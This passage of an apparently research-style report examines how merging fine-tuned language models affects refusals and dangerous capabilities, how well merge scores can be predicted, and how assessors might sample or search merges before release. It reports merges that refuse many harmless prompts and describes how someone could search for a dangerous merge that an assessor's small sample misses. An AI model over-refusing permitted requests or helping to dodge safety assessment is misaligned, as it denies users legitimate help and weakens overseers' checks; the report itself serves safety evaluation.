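A merge can also refuse much more often than the average of its parents. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of Google's Gemma-3-1B for safety tasks. One learned to grade how harmful a medical prompt is on a scale from 0 to 3, and the other learned to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. The team then merged the two versions in equal shares.

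| Model | Harm graded correctly | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The parents refused 44% of harmful prompts on average, but every merge refused more than 80%. The merges also refused about a fifth to a quarter of the harmless prompts.

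Choudhary and colleagues think the main reason is the size of the weight changes. The refusing parent was trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading parent on about 9,000. The refusing parent's changes were four to five times as large in each layer. The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, so they did not simply cancel out. TIES favors larger changes when two parents conflict, which fits this explanation.

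The size of the changes is a less obvious explanation for the linear averaging result, because averaging halves both parents' changes. Perhaps half of a very large change was still enough to trigger refusals, while half of a small one was not enough to produce grades.

To test the explanation, the researchers trained a new refusing parent on only 9,000 examples. It refused 77.0% of harmful prompts. Its merges with the grading parent refused 58.8% with linear averaging or SLERP, 69.2% with TIES, and 29.2% with DARE and TIES. The merging method mattered a great deal for this pair, unlike in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. Merges refused less when the changes were smaller, but the new parent itself also refused less, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the changes' size.

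The merged models may have kept some ability to judge harm despite their low grading scores. Random guessing among four grades would score about 25% if the grades were equally common, so a model that scores below 1% is probably not giving grades at all. It may have refused to grade instead.

This result is good evidence that refusal can dominate a merge, but it comes from one pair of very small models at one mixing weight, so it is only weak evidence of how often that happens.

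### Merging with an aligned model can restore refusals

Some people merge models to recover refusals lost in fine-tuning. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on harmless tasks and then merged each result with the original. The clearest case was Llama-3-8B trained on conversations between patients and doctors. The table shows how often it gave harmful answers to two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HEx-PHI.

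| Model | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| After medical fine-tuning | 30.1% | 38.9% |
| Linear merge with the original | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| DARE merge with the original | 5.6% | 23.4% |
| SLERP merge with the original | 5.8% | 24.3% |

The linear merge restored almost all the refusals on AdvBench and kept the medical improvement, measured by how closely its answers matched real doctors' answers. The gap between linear merging and SLERP may come partly from the mixing weights. Farn and colleagues chose λ separately for each method, based on medical performance, so the SLERP merge may have contained less of the original model. When Choudhary and colleagues used equal shares for both methods, the results were nearly identical.

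In other cases, fine-tuning had weakened refusals less, so merging had less to restore. Qwen2.5-7B originally gave harmful answers to 9.1% of the HEx-PHI requests. Medical training raised this to 12.4%, and linear merging then lowered it to 11.1%. When the model was trained to use software tools instead, merging raised the rate slightly, from 8.1% to 9.4%.

Farn and colleagues tested only direct requests, so their results do not show how well the restored refusals would withstand an attack. They also merged each model with its own ancestor. Two separately fine-tuned parents might conflict in ways that these pairs did not, as Hammoud and colleagues' results suggest.

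### Tests of dangerous capabilities in merges of fine-tuned models are missing

A brief search for WMDP tests of merged models found only those by Hu and colleagues, which covered merges of base and instruction-tuned pairs. Other tests may exist. The refusal studies by Hammoud, Ma, Choudhary, Farn and their colleagues did not measure whether merging two fine-tuned models increased hazardous knowledge, practical laboratory skills or the ability to carry out a cyberattack.

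Of the 50 harmful requests in Ma and colleagues' sample, eight were about chemical or biological harms and seven were about cybercrime. But they did not report compliance separately for each subject, and their judges assessed whether an answer was harmful, not whether its instructions would work.

The closest evidence on biology comes from the merges of Llama and OpenBioLLM. On ordinary tests of medicine and biology, the DARE and TIES merge chosen by manual search scored 74.1%, higher than Llama (68.9%) or OpenBioLLM (71.8%). It was also less likely to refuse than Llama, the more cautious parent, and gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of harmful prompts, compared with Llama's 2.1%. Hammoud and colleagues did not test the merge on hazardous biology.

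## How well can a merge's scores be predicted from its parents?

Since few people have tested merges for dangerous capabilities, an assessor might try to predict a merge's score from tests of its parents. The most accurate published method has an average error of about three to six percentage points, but it needs the merge to answer some of the questions first. Methods that use only the parents are much weaker and give just a rough ranking of which pairs will merge well. The evidence comes from ordinary benchmarks and image classifiers, so applying it to hazardous knowledge is an extrapolation.

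### Item response theory

Item response theory is a statistical method for analyzing exams such as the SAT. It gives each question a difficulty and each test-taker an ability, and calculates from these the chance of a right answer. In the simplest version, a test-taker with ability γ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(γ − β))

The difference γ − β is called the logit. If it is 0, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. A model with ability 3 has a logit of 1 on a question of difficulty 2, and a 73% chance of answering correctly. If its ability were 1, the logit would be −1 and the chance 27%. The plot of probability against the logit is an S-shaped logistic curve that flattens out near 0% and 100%.

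A single ability score can't describe a model that is good at biology and bad at arithmetic. The fuller version gives each model a list of abilities γ and each question a list of weights α, which show how much the question depends on each ability. The logit becomes α·γ − β, where α·γ is the sum of each ability times its weight. For example, if a question has difficulty β = 3 and weights of 1 and 2, a model with abilities of 2 and 1 has a logit of (1 × 2) + (2 × 1) − 3 = 1.

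These abilities are latent, meaning nobody measures them directly. A program infers them from the pattern of right and wrong answers, and they need not match any named skill.

### MERGE³ is a cheap test of the merge

Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025), in *MERGE³*, used this theory to speed up evolutionary searches for good merges. It is the method behind the 50-fold saving in Crisostomi's thesis. Its central assumption is that a merge's abilities are a weighted sum of its parents' abilities:

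γ(M) = ξ₁γ(A) + ξ₂γ(B)

The coefficients ξ₁ and ξ₂ are separate from the mixing weights, although both describe how much each parent contributes. The method estimates a merge's score as follows:

1. It calculates each question's difficulty and weights from the answers of many models on the Open LLM Leaderboard.
2. Both parents answer every question on the test, and the program fits 15 abilities to each parent's results.
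3. The merge answers a small random sample of the questions.
4. The program finds the values of ξ₁ and ξ₂ that make those answers most likely.
5. It uses the resulting abilities to predict the merge's chance of success on every other question.

The estimated score is then

(right answers in the sample + sum of the predicted chances for the other questions) / number of questions

For example, suppose a merge answers 60 of 100 sampled questions correctly on a test of 1,000, and its predicted chances of answering each of the other 900 correctly add up to 495. The estimate is (60 + 495) / 1,000 = 55.5%. A second version averages this figure with the merge's 60% score on the sample, giving about 57.8%.

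Steps 3 and 4 require someone to make the merge and run it. Mencattini and colleagues write that the estimator predicts performance "using only the endpoint models' abilities and the reduced dataset", but the reduced dataset includes the merge's own answers. MERGE³ therefore lets a developer test an existing merge with less computation, but not forecast the scores of merges that other people will make later.

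If each ξ were set to that parent's mixing weight, the method could forecast from the parents alone. But the published errors all come from ξ values fitted to the merge's answers, so they do not measure how accurate that forecast would be.

### The parents' abilities improve the estimate by about a point

Crisostomi compared the estimates with the true scores of six existing merges. The table gives the average error in percentage points on five ordinary benchmarks. The general-purpose estimator also uses item response theory, but it fits the merge's abilities using only the merge's own answers, not the parents'. The last column gives the error when the researchers used the parents' results to weight the two parts of the estimate, instead of weighting them equally.

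| Test | General-purpose estimator | MERGE³ estimator | MERGE³ estimator, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Winogrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 3.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 6.4 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 7.1 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

Averaged over the five tests, the error falls from 5.5 points to 4.6 when the estimator uses the parents' abilities, and to 3.9 with the adjustment. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from testing the merge itself. Estimates with an error of four or five points are accurate enough to guide a search, but an assessor with a limit of 60% could not safely clear a merge estimated at 56%.

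Mencattini and colleagues argue that these results support their assumption about abilities. A simpler explanation is that fitting two coefficients to 20 answers is easier than fitting 15 abilities, so their estimator could do better even if the assumption were only roughly true. They acknowledge that the assumption leaves out some ways parents can interfere with each other, but defend it by saying they are interested only in merges that improve. They also applied the estimator to merges made with TIES and DARE, which do not simply combine the parents' weights in fixed proportions.

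Mencattini and colleagues estimate that testing 1,000 candidate merges on 1,000 questions each would take 62 days on one consumer graphics processor. Their method tested 175 candidates on 100 questions each, which took 21 hours. It required 57 times fewer answers, but a factor of 5.7 came from testing fewer candidates and a factor of ten from using a shorter test.

The search that used less compute also found weaker merges. On the Japanese mathematics test, its best merge scored 42%, compared with 49% for Sakana's merge under the same conditions. With only 20 questions per candidate, the search took about 10 hours and its merge scored 34%. Using even fewer questions would save little time, because making a merge took 160 seconds and asking it ten questions took only 45 seconds.

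This saving helps people who want a more capable merge as much as it helps assessors. In another experiment, Mencattini and colleagues merged Italian, English, German and Dutch models, using just 20 science questions per language to guide the search. The merge outscored each language's own model in that language. The gains ranged from 4 percentage points in English to 19 in Dutch, where the score rose from 50% to 69%.

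### The assumption excludes the case that worries assessors

The estimator can predict that a merge will outscore both parents. Suppose a test has two questions. Parent A has a logit of 4 on the first and −1 on the second, while parent B has −1 and 4. With ξ₁ = ξ₂ = 0.5, the merge's predicted logit is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 on both.

| | Chance on question 1 | Chance on question 2 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
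| Parent A | 98.2% | 26.9% | 62.5% |
| Parent B | 26.9% | 98.2% | 62.5% |
| Merge | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.8% |

The merge's expected score is 19 points above either parent's because the logistic curve is nearly flat at the top. Falling from a logit of 4 to 1.5 lowers the score by only 16 points, while rising from −1 to 1.5 raises it by 55.

But on each question, the merge's chance is below that of the better parent. This is always true if the coefficients are non-negative and sum to one. The difficulty β is the same for everyone, so the merge's logit is then the weighted average of its parents' logits:

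logit(M) = ξ₁·logit(A) + ξ₂·logit(B)

A weighted average of two logits cannot exceed the larger one, and a higher logit always means a higher chance of answering correctly. The merge can therefore never have a better chance on a question than the parent that does better on it. If both parents have a logit of −3, or a chance of about 5%, so does the merge, whatever the coefficients.

An assessor worries most about questions that the merge can answer but neither parent can. With these coefficients, the estimator cannot predict a high chance of a correct answer on such questions, whatever the data. A low predicted score on them would therefore be no evidence that the merge is safe.

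The estimator also discards the information that would reveal such a case. In the earlier example with three possible answers, both parents ranked the right answer second, and averaging them put it first. Item response theory uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, so with both parents wrong, it would predict that the merge is wrong too.

Neither Mencattini and colleagues nor Crisostomi states that the coefficients must be non-negative or sum to one. Without those limits, the estimator can represent a merge that does better than both parents on a question. Suppose a question has difficulty 3, and α·γ is 2 for each parent. Each parent then has a logit of 2 − 3 = −1 and a 27% chance of answering correctly. If both coefficients are 1, the merge has a logit of 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and a 73% chance.

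But the program would choose such coefficients only if the merge's answers to the sampled questions were unexpectedly good. It also uses one pair of coefficients for the whole test, so it is bad at detecting a gain on a narrow topic. Suppose a merge improves on 20 questions out of 1,000, all about one dangerous technique. A random sample of 100 would contain two of them on average, and about one sample in eight would contain none.

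Crisostomi measures the opposite problem with a negative transfer rate, which is the share of questions the merge gets wrong among those that at least one parent answers correctly. An assessor would want the share the merge gets right among the questions that every parent gets wrong. Calculating this requires only the parents' and the merge's answers to each question.

### Model kinship suggests how much a merge will change, not whether it will improve

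A forecast made before the merge exists has to rely on the parents' weights or behavior. One simple measure is how similar the parents' task vectors are, meaning the weight changes from fine-tuning. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024) call this similarity model kinship in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*. One of their three ways to calculate it is the correlation between the two parents' weight changes. A correlation of 1 means that fine-tuning changed both parents in the same pattern, and 0 means that the changes are unrelated.

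They collected public merges of models based on Mistral-7B and compared kinship with merge gain, which is the merge's average score on six benchmarks minus the average of its parents' scores. The correlation was −0.50, so merges of closely related parents tended to gain less. This is weak evidence, since the p-value was 0.063, and the two figures together imply a sample of only about 15 merges. Kinship correlated more strongly with the size of the change, whether gain or loss (−0.59, p = 0.023).

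This is roughly what one would expect, because merging two nearly identical models gives a third that is nearly identical to both, so its score can hardly change. Unrelated parents leave more room for both gains and losses. Kinship is worse at predicting whether the score will rise or fall than how much it will change, and an assessor wants to know which way it will go.

A small experiment from the same work shows that kinship can be a poor predictor of a merge's scores. The researchers took three models fine-tuned from Mistral-7B and merged each pair with SLERP. All three pairs had kinship values near zero, between −0.02 and 0.05. Averaged over three benchmarks, one merge scored 1.84 points above its parents' average, one scored 0.60 below, and the third barely differed.

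Hu, Yao and colleagues then merged the merged models, repeatedly combining the best ones so far and also pairing the leading model with a distantly related one to keep progress from stalling. The best of the three original models had an average score of 66.28, and by the fifth generation the best merge scored 69.13. This gain of almost three points was larger than the gain from any single generation, so a forecast that is slightly too low for one merge could be considerably too low after several rounds.

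### The 2026 mergeability study

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a more ambitious attempt with image classifiers in *Demystifying Mergeability*. For each of two versions of CLIP, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, they fine-tuned a model on each of 20 image-recognition tasks and merged the resulting 190 pairs using five methods.

For each pair, they calculated 28 measures without merging the models. Some compare the parents' task vectors, as kinship does. Others compare the parents' internal activity on the same images, and still others compare their gradients, which show how each parent's loss would change if its weights or inputs changed slightly. The last two kinds require ten example images per task.

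The predictor multiplies each measure by a coefficient and adds the results. Zhou and colleagues chose the coefficients to make this sum correlate as strongly as possible with the merge's normalized accuracy. To calculate normalized accuracy, they divided the merge's accuracy on each parent's task by that parent's own accuracy, then averaged the two ratios. A value of 1 usually means the merge has kept both abilities in full.

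To check whether the predictor works on unfamiliar tasks, they trained it 20 times, each time leaving out a different task. They then used it to predict the results of the 19 pairs that included the missing task. The table shows the average correlation between predictions and results on these pairs.

| Merging method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding task vectors | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Averaging weights | 0.59 | 0.70 |
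| TSV (reduces overlap between task vectors first) | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| TIES | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| DARE | 0.60 | 0.68 |

These correlations are useful for choosing which pairs to merge but too low for accurate forecasts. If a predictor has correlation r with the result, the best straight-line forecast from it has a typical error √(1 − r²) times that of predicting the average result for every merge. This factor is 0.89 for r = 0.45 and 0.78 for r = 0.63. If predicting the average were typically wrong by 10 points, the ViT-B/16 predictors would reduce that error to about 8 or 9.

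Zhou and colleagues wanted to learn which properties make models merge well, and they trained their predictor to rank pairs rather than to predict exact accuracies. When they trained it to match the accuracies, the average correlation fell to about 0.15 for both versions of CLIP. A small neural network did worse than the simple sum, at 0.49 compared with 0.54 on ViT-B/16, probably because about 170 training pairs were too few.

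The gradient measures were the most informative. Parents with similar gradients merged better with every method, and removing the gradient measures lowered the average correlation by 0.15 on ViT-B/16 and 0.13 on ViT-B/32. Removing the direct comparisons of task vectors lowered it by only about 0.01. This suggests that kinship adds little to the prediction once other measures are available, at least for image classifiers.

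The best predictor also depended on the merging method. Two methods shared, on average, only 64% of their five most important measures, and some measures that predicted a better merge under one method predicted a worse one under another. Developers do not know which method people will use to merge a model they release, so they cannot rely on a single forecast for every possible merge.

Normalized accuracy has another drawback for safety, because it measures how well a merge keeps its parents' skills. A merge that does badly on its parents' tasks can still combine skills well, as in the experiments by Tam and colleagues. Averaging over two tasks can also hide a gain. A merge that scores 1.10 on one task and 0.80 on the other averages 0.95, as if it had only lost ability.

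### A scaling law would describe averages

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many experiments, that relates a model's performance to quantities such as its size or the amount of training data. One for merging might give a merge's expected loss from the size of the base model and the number of parents, but none of the studies above fits such a law.

A developer could use such a law in planning, to estimate whether merges of larger models tend to gain more or whether a tenth parent adds much to the first nine. But the law would describe the average over many possible sets of parents, so two merges with the same base model and number of parents would get the same forecast, even if one combined complementary specialists and the other near-duplicates. A law that predicted loss would also have the problem that a limit on loss may not limit the score on a test.

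### A good prediction is not an upper bound

Unlike an upper bound, correlation and average error measure only a predictor's overall accuracy, so both can look excellent even when the predictor is badly wrong about a few merges.

Suppose an assessor forecasts the scores of 1,000 merges, and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 8 points. The forecasts are one point too high or too low for 990 of the merges and 15 points too low for the other ten. The average error is 1.1 points, and the correlation between forecasts and scores is about 0.98, far better than any published result. But if one of those ten merges had a forecast of 50%, an assessor with a 60% limit would clear it, although its actual score would be 65%.

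The direction of an error matters too. A forecast that is too high leads the assessor to run an unnecessary test, while one that is too low may leave a dangerous merge untested. Correlation doesn't distinguish between these errors, and it ignores any error that all the forecasts share. If every merge scored exactly 20 points above its forecast, the correlation would still be a perfect 1.

The merges with the largest errors are also the ones that people are most likely to use. Suppose 20 merges are each forecast to score 50%. If 19 of them score exactly 50% and one scores 70%, the average error is one point. But someone who makes all 20 and shares only the best will share the one that scores 70%, so the forecast is off by 20 points for the only merge that anyone downloads.

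A theorem in both *MERGE³* and Crisostomi's thesis is false because it does not account for a similar effect. It states that if each merge's estimated score is off by at most ε on average, over random choices of test questions, then the highest estimate in the group will on average be within ε of the highest true score. Suppose that 20 merges all truly score 50%, and that each random choice of questions makes one of them, chosen at random, look 20 points better and leaves the other estimates exact. Each merge's estimate is off by one point on average, yet the highest estimate is always 70%. The proof wrongly assumes, in effect, that the average of the highest estimates cannot exceed the highest average estimate.

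Both works also prove a stricter result, in which the estimate is within ε of the true score for every merge. An assessor could then use the estimate plus ε as an upper bound on the true score. But nobody has shown that this condition holds for real language models with a useful value of ε, and the assessor would still have to run each merge to get the estimate.

An assessor could instead add a safety margin based on past errors, but justifying one would take many more merges than the six in Crisostomi's table. If 39% of all merges exceeded the margin, a random sample of six would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, an assessor would need a random sample of about 300 merges, all within the margin.

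Even then, the margin would apply only to merges chosen the same way as those in the sample. A search like Sakana's favors merges that score much higher than predicted from their parents' results, and these are the most likely to exceed the margin.

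## How many merges are possible, and which could be tested?

A thousand models fine-tuned from the same base can be merged in 499,500 different pairs, even with only one mixing weight per pair. A large company could afford to run one cheap test on every pair. But allowing a third parent, or a separate mixing weight for each layer, creates too many merges to test, and most of the models that a given model could later be merged with don't exist when it is released. An assessor can therefore test only some merges, and what they can conclude from finding no dangerous capabilities depends on how they chose which merges to test.

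### Counting the recipes

Each of n models can pair with n − 1 others. The product n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The same reasoning gives n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples.

For example, Hugging Face counted 1,962 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 8 billion weights, in late August 2026. The count appears on the page of each fine-tuned version, and this figure comes from the page for edwixx's *Qwen3-8B-Triton-Finetune*.

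| | 1,000 models | 1,962 models (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 499,500 | 1,923,741 |
| Pairs with nine mixing weights (0.1 to 0.9) | 4,495,500 | 17,313,669 |
| Triples | 166,167,000 | 1,256,844,120 |

The count of 1,962 is rough. It includes some repackaged models, such as basecompute's *Qwen3-8B*, a compressed copy for Apple computers. It also covers only models listed with Qwen3-8B as their immediate parent, although more distant descendants can be merged too. There can be many of these. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, itself a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, had 2,625 fine-tuned versions of its own by June 2026, according to the page for githubear's *Qwen-2.5-7B-BLOCK-FT*.

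Counts for the whole Qwen family are much larger. Constellation Research reported that Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives in August 2026, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in a statement to Fortune (2026). Most of these derivatives cannot be averaged with each other because they descend from models of different sizes and versions.

The table covers only one mixing weight per merge. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and choosing one of nine mixing weights for each layer gives 9³⁶ recipes, or about 2 × 10³⁴, for a single pair. Stacking layers allows even more. Akiba and colleagues considered merging two models of 32 layers each into a stack with 60 slots. Each slot can hold any of the 64 layers or stay empty, which gives 65⁶⁰ possible stacks, or about 6 × 10¹⁰⁸. They made the search manageable by fixing the order of the layers and deciding only which to include.

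Fewer of these merges behave differently than the numbers suggest, because merges whose mixing weights differ only slightly usually behave alike. But an assessor cannot assume that any two such merges will, because small changes in λ sharply changed how well some Qwen merges followed instructions.

### The cost of testing every pair

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates the cost of running Cybench, a test of hacking skills, at April 2025 prices. One run cost $2.26 on the open-weight model Llama-3.2-90B and $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1, compared with $197.14 on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, whose weights are not public.

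At $2.26 a run, testing all 4,495,500 pair recipes would cost $10.2 million. For the Qwen3-8B family, testing every pair recipe would cost $39 million, and testing one recipe for each triple would cost $2.8 billion.

These figures are rough. An 8-billion-weight model needs less computation than either of the two open models. But hosting services spread the cost of a popular model over many customers, and nobody hosts a merge that an assessor has just made. A full assessment of capability also takes much more than a single run of one test.

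Time is a separate constraint. Mencattini and colleagues found that one consumer graphics processor could test 0.67 merges an hour on 1,000 mathematics questions each. At that rate, testing all 4,495,500 recipes would take one processor 766 years, or a thousand processors just over nine months. WMDP would probably take less time per question, because the model does not write out a solution. But just making the merges, at 160 seconds each, would take one processor 23 years.

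A developer who releases one new fine-tuned model has fewer merges to test, because only those that include this model are new. With 999 possible partners and nine mixing weights, there are 8,991 recipes, which would cost about $20,000 to test at the same price. With two partners per merge, there are 498,501 combinations, even with only one recipe for each.

### Most future partners do not exist at release

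When a developer releases a new base model, nobody outside the company has fine-tuned it yet, so there are hardly any merges to list until the models it could be merged with appear. In mid-May 2026, the page for emihf's *Model Card for Qwen3-8B-SFT* showed 1,591 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, so 371 more appeared in the next 100 days. These added about 659,000 possible pairs, or 6,600 a day. Testing each new pair once, at the speed that Mencattini and colleagues measured, would keep about 410 processors running continuously.

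People can also merge models that are themselves merges. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) studied 143 models in the Qwen2.5-7B family, some of which came from several merges in a row. Hu, Yao and colleagues traced one line of Mistral merges to its eighth generation, where someone merged StrangeMerges_20 with another model to make StrangeMerges_21. Starting with 1,000 models and adding one equal-weight merge of each pair gives 500,500 models, which can form about 125 billion pairs.

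Some of those pairs produce nothing new. Averaging A with B and then averaging the result with C gives ¼A + ¼B + ½C, which is also a single merge of three parents. Repeated linear averaging therefore produces only merges that a list of multi-parent merges would already contain. This isn't true of TIES, which drops some changes at each step, so the order of the merges can matter. If someone fine-tunes a merged model before merging it again, the result also depends on that training, which a list made at release could not have included.

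### A random sample limits the share of failures

Suppose a recipe fails when its merged model scores above the assessor's limit, and let p be the share of recipes on the list that fail. If an assessor picks 300 recipes at random, the chance that they all pass is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. If p is 1%, that chance is 4.9%. So if all 300 pass, that is strong evidence, at the 95% confidence level, that fewer than about 1% of the recipes on the list fail.

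This costs only $678 at the Cybench price, and the guarantee does not depend on any theory of how merging works. But up to 1% of the 4,495,500 recipes, or about 45,000, could still fail. Testing a sample of 3,000 and finding no failures would lower that limit to about 4,500. If only one recipe on the list fails, a sample of 300 has one chance in 15,000 of including it, and an assessor who wants a 95% chance of finding it has to test 95% of the list.

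Failures may also share a parent. Suppose every merge that includes a particular one of the 1,000 models fails. That model appears in 8,991 recipes, or 0.2% of the list, and a random sample of 300 would miss all of them 55% of the time. A better design is to pair the models at random and test one merge from each of the 500 pairs. Every model then appears once, so the 500 tests are certain to include a merge that fails.

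Researchers sample for the same reason. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) used 12 fine-tuned versions of each of four base models. There are 924 ways to choose six models from 12, so the researchers drew 15 random sets for each size of merge and reported the average performance. This is a sensible way to compare merging methods, but an assessor is more interested in the highest score, and a random sample of 15 has less than a 2% chance of including the best of 924 sets.

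### Pairwise coverage assumes that failures have few causes

Software engineers have a similar problem with programs that have many settings. They use combinatorial testing, which relies on the observation that most faults depend on only a few settings. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) cites research on real software in which testing every combination of two settings would have found 70% of the faults, every combination of three would have found 90%, and every combination of six would have found all of them.

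A covering array is a list of tests in which every combination of values for any t settings appears at least once. With t = 2, this is pairwise coverage. For a system with four settings and three possible values for each, *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) gives an array of 10 tests, compared with 3⁴ = 81 for a complete list. The smallest possible array has nine. Here is one for merges, with three candidates for each parent:

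| Test | First parent | Second parent | Method | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | B1 | Linear | 0.25 |
| 2 | A1 | B2 | SLERP | 0.75 |
| 3 | A1 | B3 | TIES | 0.5 |
| 4 | A2 | B1 | SLERP | 0.5 |
| 5 | A2 | B2 | TIES | 0.25 |
| 6 | A2 | B3 | Linear | 0.75 |
| 7 | A3 | B1 | TIES | 0.75 |
| 8 | A3 | B2 | Linear | 0.5 |
| 9 | A3 | B3 | SLERP | 0.25 |

If A1 and B2 always make a dangerous merge, test 2 will reveal it. But if they do so only when merged with TIES, all nine tests will pass, because the array never tries those three settings together. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019) states that covering all combinations of up to τ settings is effectively as good as testing everything, assuming that no failure involves more than τ of them.

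This assumption is well supported for ordinary software. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) cites studies in which failures typically involved one or two settings and generally fewer than six. The merging studies discussed here contain no comparable evidence, and some of their results count against the assumption. Sakana's Japanese mathematics merge needed suitable parents, the right method and carefully chosen mixing weights, which is more than two settings. Akiba and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models store knowledge across many layers, so a failure caused by only two layers seems unlikely.

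Covering arrays can be very small when each setting has only two values, and one could treat each parent as a setting that is either in or out of a merge. For example, 13 merges can include every pair of 1,000 models at least once if each model is assigned to a different set of seven merges. There are 1,716 such sets, which is enough for 1,000 models, and any two of them share at least one merge because 7 + 7 is more than 13.

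However, each of these merges would have about 540 parents, so an equal average would give each parent a mixing weight of about 0.2%. In Zhou and Rodolà's experiments, adding a benign partner in equal shares removed almost all of the misalignment, so a dangerous pair would probably be undetectable among hundreds of other parents. A parent's contribution shrinks as others join, whereas a faulty software setting usually stays faulty when other settings change. To test pairs of parents at realistic mixing weights, an assessor has to make all 499,500 two-parent merges, which would cost $1.1 million for one recipe each.

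Pairwise coverage is more useful for exploring the settings of a few chosen parents. Even there, a failed test does not identify the cause, because each test in the table contains six pairs of settings and any of them could be responsible. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) describes locating arrays, which include extra tests so that the pattern of failures identifies the combination at fault.

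### Screening by predicted gain

An assessor with a limited budget could predict which merges will gain the most and test only those. The predictors that Zhou and colleagues built for image classifiers could rank new pairs of models before they are merged.

Suppose a predictor's predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with the true gains, and both follow a bell curve. Testing the 1% of pairs with the highest predictions would take 4,995 tests and cost about $11,300. These tests would include about 35% of the 500 pairs with the largest true gains (the top 0.1%) and miss the other 325 or so. A random sample of the same size would include only 1% of those 500 pairs.

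It might be possible to rate models one at a time, which would take 1,000 measurements instead of 499,500. *Will it Merge?* (2026) found a close link between how well a fine-tuned model's new knowledge survives merging and how well the base model did on the fine-tuning data before training. Models whose knowledge survived well also stayed stable with different groups of partners. Zhou and colleagues are more doubtful that merging success is a property of a single model, and their best predictors changed with the merging method. Rating models by the base model's performance also requires the fine-tuning data, which many people never publish.

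Both approaches predict how well a merge keeps what its parents learned, so they may give a low rank to a merge that gains a new ability. If the assessor finds no dangerous capabilities, that result therefore applies only to the merges tested, and confidence about the rest depends entirely on the predictor.

### Searching for the worst case

Someone who wants a dangerous merge needs to find only one. They can search for it by scoring a few merges, dropping the worst and trying variations of the best. The number of possible merges therefore matters much less than it would if they tested every merge or picked at random.

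In an idealized example, each of a merge's 36 layers comes from either parent A or parent B. One choice is better for each layer, and it raises the score by the same amount whatever the other layers are. There are 2³⁶ possible recipes, about 69 billion, and only one gets every layer right. A random sample of 300 would almost certainly miss it, but a tester can find it in 37 tests by scoring any starting recipe, then switching each layer in turn and keeping the switch only if the score goes up. Real layers interact and test scores contain noise, so a real search takes longer and can get stuck, but Sakana's search found a very unusual merge in only 1,000 trials.

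Even a random search can find a failing recipe that an assessor's small sample missed. Suppose 0.5% of the recipes fail. An assessor who sampled 300 would find no failures 22% of the time. Someone who tried 1,000 random recipes and could recognize a failure would find at least one 99.3% of the time. To keep that person's chance below 5%, the failing share would have to be below about 0.005%, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 58,000 tests with no failures. That is about 58 times as many tests as the random searcher runs, and a guided search widens the gap by an amount that nobody can calculate in advance.

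The assessor can respond by searching too, running an optimizer over the available parents, methods and mixing weights to maximize the score on a test of the dangerous capability. A search with 1,000 trials would cost $2,260 at the Cybench price. Mencattini and colleagues searched for seven rounds, with 25 merges in each. They then scored the final merge on questions the search had not used, which an assessor should also do to avoid an inflated score.

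If the search finds a merge above the limit, that proves one exists, and no further statistics are needed. If it finds none, the result is harder to interpret, because it shows only that this search found nothing with these parents and this much compute. Mencattini and colleagues' search used less compute than Sakana's and found a weaker merge, so an assessor who ran only the smaller search could have missed a merge above the limit. Finding none is reassuring only to the extent that other people won't search harder, choose better parents or merge with models released later.

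The table compares the methods for 1,000 existing models, at $2.26 a test.

| Method | Tests | Cost | What a clean result proves | Assumption needed to clear other merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair at nine mixing weights | 4,495,500 | $10.2 million | No recipe on the list fails | People will use only recipes on the list |
| Random sample of those recipes | 300 | $678 | Fewer than about 1% of them fail, with 95% confidence | People choose merges at random from the same list |
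| One merge of every pair | 499,500 | $1.1 million | No pair fails with that recipe | Failures need at most two parents and do not depend on the recipe |
| Pairwise coverage of four settings with three values each | 9 | $20 | No combination of two settings always causes a failure | Failures involve at most two settings |
| Screening, top 1% of pairs | 4,995 | $11,300 | The pairs with the highest predicted gains pass | The predictor ranks dangerous pairs near the top |
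| Worst-case search | 1,000 | $2,260 | This search found no failure | Nobody will search more effectively |

An assessor can also combine these methods. Testing a random sample of the pairs that screening rejected would show whether the predictor misses many failures, and the highest-scoring merges from any of the other methods would be good starting points for a search.

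## What should be tested before a model's weights are released?

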